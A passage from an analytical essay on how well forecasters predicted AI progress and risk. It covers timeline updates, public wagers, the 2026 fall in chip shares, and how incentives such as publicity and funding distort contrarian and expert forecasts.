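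The same experts were too optimistic about green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Someone who had concluded from the AI forecasts that experts underestimate new technology would have lost money betting on hydrogen. A formula that extended the current trend beat the individual forecasters across the 38 questions.

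### The fast forecasters were slow too

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon far exceeds human ability. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a good forecasting record. In 2021 he wrote a forecast of the years up to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described as reading like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Todd estimates that actual progress has been 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes the scenario slightly too fast but still one of the most accurate forecasts.

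The group then overcorrected. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports that it pushed its forecast for autonomous AI research back to the early 2030s, and that Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. In April 2026 he brought forward his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had become slightly shorter.

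The sharpest change came in November. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a multiple that high by November 2026 below 4%.

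All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, previously gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Simpler methods that Lifland and colleagues tried, such as extending the trend in how much research Anthropic has automated, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

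### Correcting the forecasts or reversing them

Since most errors in forecasts of AI capabilities were in the same direction, a reader could have improved the forecasts by correcting for them. For example, if milestones have tended to arrive in 60% of the time forecasters expected, and forecasters now expect one in 20 months, the corrected forecast is 12 months. This still relies on the forecasters, because the corrected forecast would change if theirs did.

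A sceptical contrarian who heard experts predict rapid progress, suspected hype, and bet on a slowdown would have lost on every row of Todd's table. The same bet would have done a little better against company heads, whose forecast dates were too early, but the right correction was to add some months, not to expect a standstill. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes the next big test of those forecasts. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, which is now.

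How long the bias will last depends on its cause. Todd blames two mistakes. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the old trend. He also misjudged how test scores rise. They tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as more like one from 10% to 12%. He fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts then improved.

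If other forecasters have already corrected for past errors, someone who keeps adding the old correction will overshoot. A reader who subtracted a little from economists' bond forecasts in late 2021 made that mistake. Some AI forecasts have also predicted faster progress than occurred, even recently. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. On that path, AI might have completed eight-hour programming tasks with a 50% success rate by August. Instead, progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. The length of tasks AI could handle doubled about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 before that.

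There is also reason to expect the bias to continue, because average forecasts tend to react slowly to news and so fall behind for as long as AI progress keeps accelerating. If METR is right that AI is now speeding up AI research, people who extrapolate from last year will underestimate progress again. But forecasters disagree about whether progress will keep accelerating, and we can't settle that from their past errors.

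A reader who is unsure whether the bias persists could apply part of the correction. At even odds, the 20-month forecast becomes 16 months, halfway between 12 and 20. The correction should also apply only to the kinds of question that produced it, because forecasters underestimated the speed of change on tests, programming and mathematics, but not on jobs.

### Wagers

A few sceptics have bet money on their views. In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI image generators would learn to follow complicated descriptions by June 2025. To win, Alexander needed an AI to get at least three of five prompts right, one of which asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. He announced after three months that he had won, but withdrew the claim when readers disputed the pictures. He won the bet in 2025.

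In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT the midterm exam from his labour economics course, and it got a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. In March 2023 OpenAI's new model, GPT-4, got an A on the same exam. Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades, and that GPT-4 was the wolf. Barnett had effectively won the six-year bet within three months.

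Marcus chose better odds at the end of 2024, when he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on ten difficult tasks, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, the bet is good for Marcus if he thinks AI has more than a one in eleven chance (about 9%) of falling short, even if he expects to lose. Brundage needs to be at least 91% sure that AI will succeed for the bet to make sense for him.

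Some opponents have recorded probabilities instead of staking money. Christiano and Yudkowsky, who had long argued about whether AI would advance smoothly or in jumps, published their probabilities that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI did win gold, which favours Yudkowsky's view by about 2 to 1. Someone who had given the two views even odds should therefore move only to about 67% for his.

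These wagers are few and were chosen by the people involved, so they can't be used to estimate how often sceptics win. Among them, sceptics who offered even odds that AI couldn't do something by a given date have tended to lose.

### A bet on the end of the world

Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone, but a normal bet on that is worthless to him because he could lose money and would never be alive to collect any winnings.

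Someone who bets that AI will end the world can't collect after winning, so in January 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. If people are still living on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. If AI has ended the world by then, Yudkowsky will have had the use of the $100 and never repays it.

The bet is in effect a $100 loan from Caplan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which Yudkowsky doesn't repay if the world ends by 2030. If safe investments earn 2% a year above inflation, Caplan's $100 would have grown to about $129 by 2030 without the bet. With the bet, he gets $200 if the world survives, so he comes out ahead on average if the chance of survival is above 129 ÷ 200, or about 65%. Yudkowsky comes out ahead if the chance of the world ending by then is above about 35%.

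That doesn't prove that Yudkowsky's estimate in 2017 was above 35%. The stake was small, and he joked that he was exploiting Caplan's remarkable record of winning bets to save the world. A bet like this also can't measure small risks. At a 5% chance of the world ending, the fair repayment would be about $136, compared with $129 at no risk. A slightly different interest rate, or a little doubt about whether the borrower will repay in 13 years, would change the repayment by more than that.

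### The fall in AI shares

The PHLX Semiconductor Index follows 30 makers of computer chips and chip equipment, whose profits depend heavily on AI. It more than doubled between the end of 2025 and its record close on 22 June 2026, but by 4 December it had fallen 36% from that peak. It fell 15% in October and 12% in November. Ehsan (2026) notes in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* that the index had not fallen more than 10% in two consecutive months since 2008.

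Closing levels of the PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index (SOX) show what a short seller would have made by selling $100 of the index on various dates and buying it back on 4 December. The levels come from Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026) and EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026) and *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026).

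| Date of the bet | Index | Result by 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 7,083 | $32 loss |
| 23 April 2026 | 10,079 | $7 gain |
| 22 June 2026 | 14,635 | $36 gain |
| 6 October 2026 | 13,218 | $29 gain |
| 30 October 2026 | 10,689 | $12 gain |
| 20 November 2026 | 8,409 | $11 loss |

Borrowing fees, and dividends owed to the shares' owners, would make the real results a little worse.

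The first bet would not have lasted until December. Suppose the short seller had $100 of her own and a broker with the same one-quarter rule as in the earlier example. Once the index had risen 60%, she would have owed $160 of shares and had $40 left, a quarter of what she owed. The index passed that level between late April and late June, and the broker would have started closing her position at a loss of about 60%. A seller who started on 23 April would have kept her position and gained $7, but she would have been down 45% at the peak.

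Investor sentiment would not have helped much in deciding when to sell. Fund managers were at their most optimistic in years in February 2026, which a contrarian would read as a signal to sell. The index didn't close above 10,000 until 23 April, so someone who shorted it in February would have made at most about 6% by December, after being down at least 46% in June.

People who got the date right made a lot of money. Hillerberg (2026), in *Nvidia short sellers beat GameStop*, reports that those betting against Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, made $14.7 billion in ten trading days to early November, the most on any US share in at least ten years. That total excludes any earlier losses. Baystreet.ca's *Why The Big Short's Bet Against AI Might Not Pan Out* reports that Michael Burry, famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, had his largest short positions in companies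 such as Oracle. His profit depends on when he opened and closed those positions, so a list of them can't show what he earned.

Optimists about AI lost money too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, ran a hedge fund, Situational Awareness, that bet heavily on AI shares with borrowed money. In the summer of 2026, 赵 reported, a sharp fall forced the fund to sell most of its publicly traded shares at a discount in a single block. A firm that tracks short selling found no sign that short sellers had coordinated against the fund, and blamed its concentrated, crowded positions and heavy borrowing. Aschenbrenner had correctly expected rapid AI progress.

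Betting on AI progress is different from betting on AI companies' share prices. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October was 103% higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes, yet its shares fell 25% in November. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn at a yearly rate of about $50 billion, almost 20% below its own target, according to press reports that Ehsan cites. So in the same year, forecasters expected too little of the technology and investors seem to have paid too much for the companies selling it. A contrarian who bet against both AI progress and the companies' shares would have lost the first bet and, with good timing, won the second.

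### Why the record doesn't settle the risk

There is little evidence that people who were wrong about AI progress are also wrong about AI risk, though they might be. The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the participants in its 2022 tournament who were most accurate on the short-term questions gave higher or lower chances of catastrophe. The correlations were all close to zero, so an outsider can't use accuracy on those questions to decide whose estimate of the risk to believe.

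The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence too. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If the 20% is spread evenly from 2023 to 2100, the worried group would have given about a 99% chance of no catastrophe by now, and the sceptics nearly 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.99, so three years without a catastrophe should hardly change anyone's view. They should change it even less if most of the danger comes later, when AI is more capable.

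The record of progress forecasts affects the risk of catastrophe indirectly, because the institute's 2026 panel thought a catastrophe much more likely if AI progresses rapidly. Anyone who accepts that view and now expects rapid progress because of the past two years should raise their estimate of the risk. But the panel's figures are also forecasts, and nobody has been able to check them.

Some evidence may come sooner. The 22 participants looked for questions whose answers will be known by 2030 and would change their opinions the most. More of the 2022 tournament's questions also resolve in 2030.

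### Belief and precaution

Someone who doubts the experts' estimate of AI risk can still have good reason to act on it. Suppose experts estimate a 5% chance of a disaster that destroys everything, and a precaution costing 0.1% of everything people have would halve that chance. If the experts are right, the precaution removes 2.5 percentage points of risk, which is worth 25 times its cost.

A contrarian who thinks the experts exaggerate puts the risk of disaster at 1% instead of 5%. The precaution then removes half a percentage point of risk, which is still worth five times its cost. She can be 99% sure the disaster won't happen and still pay for the precaution, as people do when they insure their houses. Even if she gives it only a 40% chance of working at all, it's worth twice its cost.

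Her doubts would change the decision only if they lowered her estimate of the risk below 0.2%, the point at which half the risk equals the cost. The sceptics among the 22 participants put the risk at 0.12%, so they could consistently refuse to pay. So could LeCun, who puts it below 0.01%. Discounting the experts' estimate, even heavily, usually leaves it above 0.2%.

Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on how much it sacrifices as well as on the size of the risk. Suppose it halves the risk but gives up 1% of everything. It is worthwhile at a 5% risk, which it cuts by 2.5 percentage points, but not at a 1% risk, which it cuts by half a point. A contrarian whose doubts lower her estimate from 5% to 1% should therefore act differently. Slowing down AI could sacrifice that much if it delays new medicines or other large benefits. The assumption that a precaution halves the risk is also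 only a guess, and a clumsy one could make matters worse, for instance by leaving the lead to a less careful developer.

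## How do incentives to sell contrarian views distort the debate?

Caplan and Marcus staked money on their forecasts about AI. Most public forecasters earn their living from employers, clients, readers or donors, and the forecast that earns them the most isn't always the one they believe.

### A prize for being right

Suppose ten economists each have to predict whether there will be a recession next year. They have the same information, and all put the chance of no recession at 70%. A newspaper will write about those who turn out to be right, and they will equally share publicity with a total value of 1.

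Suppose an economist thinks there is a 30% chance of a recession, and the forecasters who turn out to be right split the publicity equally. If nine others predict no recession and she joins them, she has a 70% chance of a tenth of the publicity, or 7% on average. If she predicts a recession instead, she has a 30% chance of all of it, or 30% on average. She gets more than four times as much publicity on average by dissenting, even though she thinks she will probably be wrong.

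The others can make the same calculation. Two dissenters would each expect 0.15, and three would each expect 0.10. At that point the seven who still predict no recession also expect 0.10 each (0.7 ÷ 7), so nobody gains by switching. A newspaper reader would see three economists warning of a recession and seven disagreeing, although all ten hold the same view.

Competing for publicity makes some of the forecasts insincere, but the ten together are more informative because the share of economists predicting no recession, seven in ten, matches the chance of no recession. If employers paid only for accuracy, all ten would predict no recession, and a reader might think a recession was impossible.

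This example is a simple case of the model in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999). In the full model, employers value accuracy as well as publicity. Suppose each economist in the example also gets a bonus for being right, regardless of how many others are right. Once the bonus is worth about 58% as much as the publicity, no economist gains by dissenting, and all ten predict no recession.

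### Economists who live by publicity

Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth that 129 firms gave the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. Industrial companies use forecasts mainly for planning, so they should care most about accuracy. Independent consultants have to attract clients, so publicity is worth more to them. The independents' forecasts differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average, and the industrial companies' by 0.37. Mitchell and Pearce found a similar pattern in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey, where independent forecasters made more radical predictions about interest rates and exchange rates than forecasters at financial institutions did.

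This evidence is indirect. Economists with unusual views may be more likely to leave a bank and set up on their own, in which case their forecasts would be sincere. The type of employer also explained only about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts differed from the consensus. But the independents had the largest errors as well as the boldest forecasts, as one would expect if they were giving up accuracy for attention. Competition for attention could also help explain Denrell and Fang's finding that the economists with the largest number of correct extreme forecasts had worse records overall.

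In the model, a dissenter must occasionally be right to earn anything. Laster and colleagues also mention a "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the card index in which journalists used to keep phone numbers. It holds that reporters call an economist who always predicts a crash whenever they need a pessimist, whether or not a crash comes. This hypothesis fits predictions of AI catastrophe better than the model does, because nobody has been able to score those predictions for accuracy.

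Averaging forecasts removes much of the distortion that a contest creates. When too many forecasters go high to stand out, low forecasts become rare, so some forecasters switch to them and the average stays close to an honest estimate. In the newsletter's data, the consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records, and its typical error was 22% smaller than the average firm's. Four firms beat the consensus from 1977 to 1986 and ten did from 1987 to 1995, but none did in both periods.

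Averaging forecasts doesn't remove bias when the forecasters' incentives all push the same way. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik found that stock analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to move to a better job, even after allowing for accuracy. When an analyst's firm had helped to sell a company's shares, accuracy mattered less to the analyst's career and optimism mattered more. The average of such analysts' forecasts is too high, and a reader has to adjust it downward.

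### How much to take off

Forecasters usually have some information of their own. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses a contest in which many such forecasters compete and the closest wins. Suppose everyone starts from a growth forecast of 2%, and one economist's own research points to 4%. If she thinks the two are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 3%. But if growth is far from 2%, few rivals will have come close, so she has a better chance of winning if she forecasts above 3%.

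Let *r* be the precision of her research relative to that of the shared forecast. An honest forecaster gives her research a weight of

*r* ÷ (1 + *r*)

and a forecaster in the contest gives it

(√(*r*² + 4*r*) − *r*) ÷ 2

When *r* is 1, the honest weight is 50% and the contest weight is about 62%, so she announces about 3.2%. When *r* is 0.1, meaning that she knows little beyond what everyone knows, the weights are 9% and 27%, so she announces about 2.5% instead of the honest 2.2%. When *r* is 10, the two weights are almost the same. The people who know least therefore exaggerate most relative to the honest weight.

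A reader who knows *r* can work backwards from the published forecast to the honest one. In the example with poor research, the reader would remove about two thirds of the gap between her forecast and the shared 2%. The corrected forecast is still above 2%, so even a forecast exaggerated threefold is evidence for higher growth.

At least part of forecasters' exaggeration is probably honest error rather than a response to contests. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* shows that individual forecasters change their forecasts too much after news, and that people who don't forecast for a living do the same, even though they have no clients to impress.

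### The pressure to agree

Reputation can also push forecasters towards the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen consider a forecaster whose readers judge how well informed she is by comparing her forecast with the outcome. If the consensus is 2% and her research shows 4%, her best guess might be 3%. When readers take her forecast at face value, she does best to pretend that her research showed 3%, the outcome she expects, so she publishes 2.5%. Once readers expect this shading, it no longer works, and forecasts become vaguer instead of biased.

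Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that to protect their reputations with employers, company managers and investors can rationally copy one another and ignore what they know. A manager who loses money on the same investment as everyone else can blame bad luck, but one who loses it alone looks incompetent.

Employers seem to punish boldness in beginners. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced stock analysts strayed less from the consensus than experienced ones and were more likely to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, even when the forecasts were equally accurate. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts with more experience and better records were more likely to be bold, and that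 bold forecasts were more accurate than those that stayed with the herd.

The studies of herding and of exaggeration are compatible. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude from research on analysts' earnings forecasts that analysts as a group exaggerate their differences from the consensus, and beginners may do so less. For an outsider, dissent is stronger evidence when the dissenter has something to lose. A junior analyst who defies the consensus risks her job, so she probably believes what she says, while an independent consultant who defies it may be trying to attract clients.

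### Who gets into the news

Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, compared 386 prominent people who reject the scientific consensus on climate change with the 386 most-cited climate scientists. Among about 100,000 English-language articles, the contrarians appeared in 49% more than the scientists did (26,072 versus 17,530). In 30 mainstream outlets, the two groups appeared almost equally often (2,482 articles for the contrarians and 2,463 for the scientists), so most of the contrarians' lead came from blogs and smaller sites.

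Many of the contrarians were politicians or businesspeople, who might have been in the news anyway, so Petersen and colleagues also compared the 224 contrarians who had published at least one paper on climate with the 224 most-cited scientists. The scientists appeared in 38% more articles in mainstream outlets than these contrarians did, although other researchers had cited the scientists' work more than seven times as often.

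The study can't show that being a contrarian gets people into the news. In their *Addendum* (2020), Petersen and colleagues say they did not aim to measure this. They took the contrarians' names from sources such as the speakers' list of a sceptics' conference and a website that profiles climate sceptics, so many of them were already prominent. They also counted every mention, including hostile ones. The 386 scientists are a small part of their field, while the list of contrarians is fairly complete, so the totals don't show how coverage divides between the two groups.

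News coverage can misrepresent a field even if everyone in it is sincere. Suppose 100 experts on AI include five who think catastrophe is nearly certain, five who think it is impossible and 90 who are somewhere in between. If reporters are ten times as likely to call an expert at either extreme as one in between, those ten will supply slightly more than half of the quotations (100 out of every 190). A reader would think the field had split into two camps.

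### Burry's newsletter and his bets

Michael Burry closed his hedge fund in November 2025 and started a newsletter, *Cassandra Unchained*, a few days later. It cost $39 a month and soon had more than 21,000 subscribers, according to *Michael Burry launches Substack newsletter after closing hedge fund* (2025). By August 2026 it had 300,044 subscribers, according to 龙's *今年赚1亿美元！做“大空头”不如做“大V”* ("$100 million this year: better to be an influencer than a 'Big Short'"). If they all paid the yearly price of $379, he would take in $113.7 million a year.

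That figure is a ceiling, as 龙 explains, because the total includes people who read the free version. In June, Reletter's page on *Cassandra Unchained* put the number of paying subscribers in the tens of thousands. That would mean annual revenue of between about $8 million (20,000 subscribers) and $34 million (90,000), before the publishing platform takes its share.

The Chinese financial press reported that his bets against AI shares were going badly. 金融界's *做大空头不如当网红？* (2026) ("Better an internet celebrity than a big short seller?") reports that on 30 June he sold Nvidia short at $198.09 and added bets against other companies and a fund of chip shares. It points out that shares in one of those companies, the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials, had risen more than 113% since January. But he disclosed that bet only at the end of June, so the rise doesn't show how much he had lost.

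Chip shares then fell sharply in the autumn. 格隆汇's *“大空头”Burry加码做空纳指及半导体股，警告AI热潮或陷入“牛市陷阱”* (2026) ("'Big Short' Burry adds to bets against the Nasdaq and chip shares") reports that on 12 November Burry doubled his put options on the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies weighted heavily towards technology. Put options gain value when the price falls. He also bought new puts, expiring in early 2027, on a fund of chip shares.

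Burry's subscribers multiplied while the press was reporting his losses, so a pessimist can sell his views for a long time before anyone knows whether they are right. Burry is less pessimistic with his own money than his reputation suggests. In one post he describes his portfolio as "mostly long most of the time", meaning that he mainly owns shares and hopes they will rise. This year he has bought shares in PayPal, the clothing company Lululemon and the Chinese retailer JD.com, all of which he thought were undervalued.

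In *Short Thoughts May 10, 2026*, Burry (2026) calls himself "a meme for the number of times I have called a crash". He replies with a list of calls he says he got right, including those of 2000 and 2007. Like the lists of vindicated scientists, his list can't show his success rate without the calls that failed.

According to 董's *“大空头”再炮轰* ("The 'Big Short' opens fire again"), Burry wrote on 13 August that the AI industry's financing was far more dangerous than Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. He had disclosed larger bets against Nvidia less than three weeks earlier, so he stood to gain if his warning led readers to sell, but he would also lose money if he was wrong. He says much of the demand for Nvidia's chips comes from financing kept off companies' balance sheets, and not from final customers. Investors can check this against company accounts,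 so readers don't have to decide how much his motives matter.

### Money on each side of the AI debate

Other sceptics also sell their views. Gary Marcus and the writer Ed Zitron both offer paid newsletters, and the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published the book *The AI Con* in 2025. Warnings about AI sell too. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a *New York Times* bestseller the same year, and the institute they work for depends on donations and would struggle to raise them if donors stopped fearing AI.

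Much of the money for research on catastrophic risk comes from a few wealthy donors. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In early 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical work on AI safety. Researchers who depend on such grants have a reason not to conclude that the risk is negligible, just as those at AI companies have a reason not to conclude that it is intolerable. But the donors' interests are mixed, because Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large donor to work on AI risk, were early investors in Anthropic and gain if AI companies prosper.

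AI companies can profit from playing down the danger of AI and from playing up their products' power. Reassurance helps them win customers and avoid regulation, while talk of machines that will soon outdo scientists attracts investors. In August 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, announced more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour safeguards. Anthropic's critics say that rules it can easily afford would burden smaller rivals.

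LeCun has interests as well. He played down the risk while he worked for Meta, which was giving its AI models away and opposed limits on doing so. In late 2025 he left to start a company that builds a different kind of AI system, so he now gains if investors believe language models are a dead end.

### What a motive proves

Nearly everyone in this debate profits from their view, so consistently ignoring people who do would exclude almost all of them. A reader who ignores them on only one side will end up agreeing with the other, whatever the evidence.

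A motive matters because it changes how likely people are to say something if it is false. Suppose a paid sceptic would call AI shares overpriced 95% of the time if they were and 80% of the time if they weren't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so a listener who thought there was a 50% chance that the shares were overpriced should move to 54%. The listener should drop below 50% only if the sceptic were more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true. But newsletter readers don't pay more for false warnings than for true ones, and neither do the donors who fund research on AI risk.

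Reassurance from an AI company comes closer to meeting that condition, because a company with a dangerous product has more need to reassure people than one with a safe product. But companies with safe products also say that they are safe, and they can usually offer better evidence, so the warning sign is weak evidence rather than the reassurance itself.

The measured effect of a motive on forecasts can be modest. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025) summarises a study by Benjamin Kay, Aeimit Lakdawala and Jane Ryngaert of economists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey. When a Republican was president, economists with Republican ties forecast growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than those with Democratic ties, and their forecasts were less accurate than at other times. A reader who sees one of them predict 3% growth under a Republican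 president might subtract a few tenths of a point.

Statements deserve more weight when the speaker expects to lose something by making them. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million (OpenAI later dropped the condition). Suppose 30% of employees in his position would refuse if they had seen real danger, and 5% if they hadn't. A refusal would then be six times as likely from someone who had seen real danger, which would raise a listener's probability that he had seen it from 50% to 86%, compared with 54% for the paid sceptic.

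Some sceptics argue that warnings from AI companies are advertising, since a product that might destroy the world sounds powerful. That is plausible for a chief executive who warns of catastrophe while raising money. It is less plausible when the company also delays a release or supports rules that would bind it, and it doesn't explain employees who give up shares or jobs to speak out. But former employees can later build careers on their warnings, so they also have something to gain.

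### Correcting for the incentives

The best protection against these incentives is a scored record, because it lets readers decide how much weight to give the next forecast without judging the forecaster's motives. If the forecasts in a paid newsletter come true as often as the writer's stated probabilities imply, readers can use them however much the writer earns. Scoring has to cover every forecast, including the dull ones, and continue after the forecaster becomes famous. A pundit's poor record doesn't justify simply betting the opposite way, and a fund that bet against Jim Cramer's recommendations lost money.

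Stating odds makes it possible to score a forecast. The claim "AI is a bubble" can't be proved wrong unless someone specifies a price and a date, and "AI could kill everyone" is compatible with both a 1% chance and a 95% chance. If a reader had privately asked each of the ten economists in the example for a probability, all ten would have said 70%, and their apparent disagreement would have disappeared. Anonymous surveys are meant to elicit such private estimates, but Ottaviani and Sørensen cite research suggesting that forecasters behave much the same in them as in public surveys.

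Publicity can also distort stated odds. CXO Advisory, LeCompte's website, summarises research which found that forecasters who want to beat one another announce probabilities that are too extreme, and that readers should move them towards 50%. That makes sense for a yes-or-no question on which a reader has no other information. It makes less sense for human extinction, because 50% is not a natural starting point for a disaster that has never happened. A reader should instead move LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% and Yudkowsky's 95% towards their own prior.

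Disclosing a bet helps readers only if they know how much is at stake. Someone who bets $1,000 on a crash and earns $100,000 from articles predicting one has little to lose by being wrong, while someone who has bet half their savings has a lot to lose. Burry publishes many of his trades, which most pundits don't do. But he hasn't said how many of his subscribers pay, so readers can't compare what he would lose if AI shares recovered with what he earns by doubting them.
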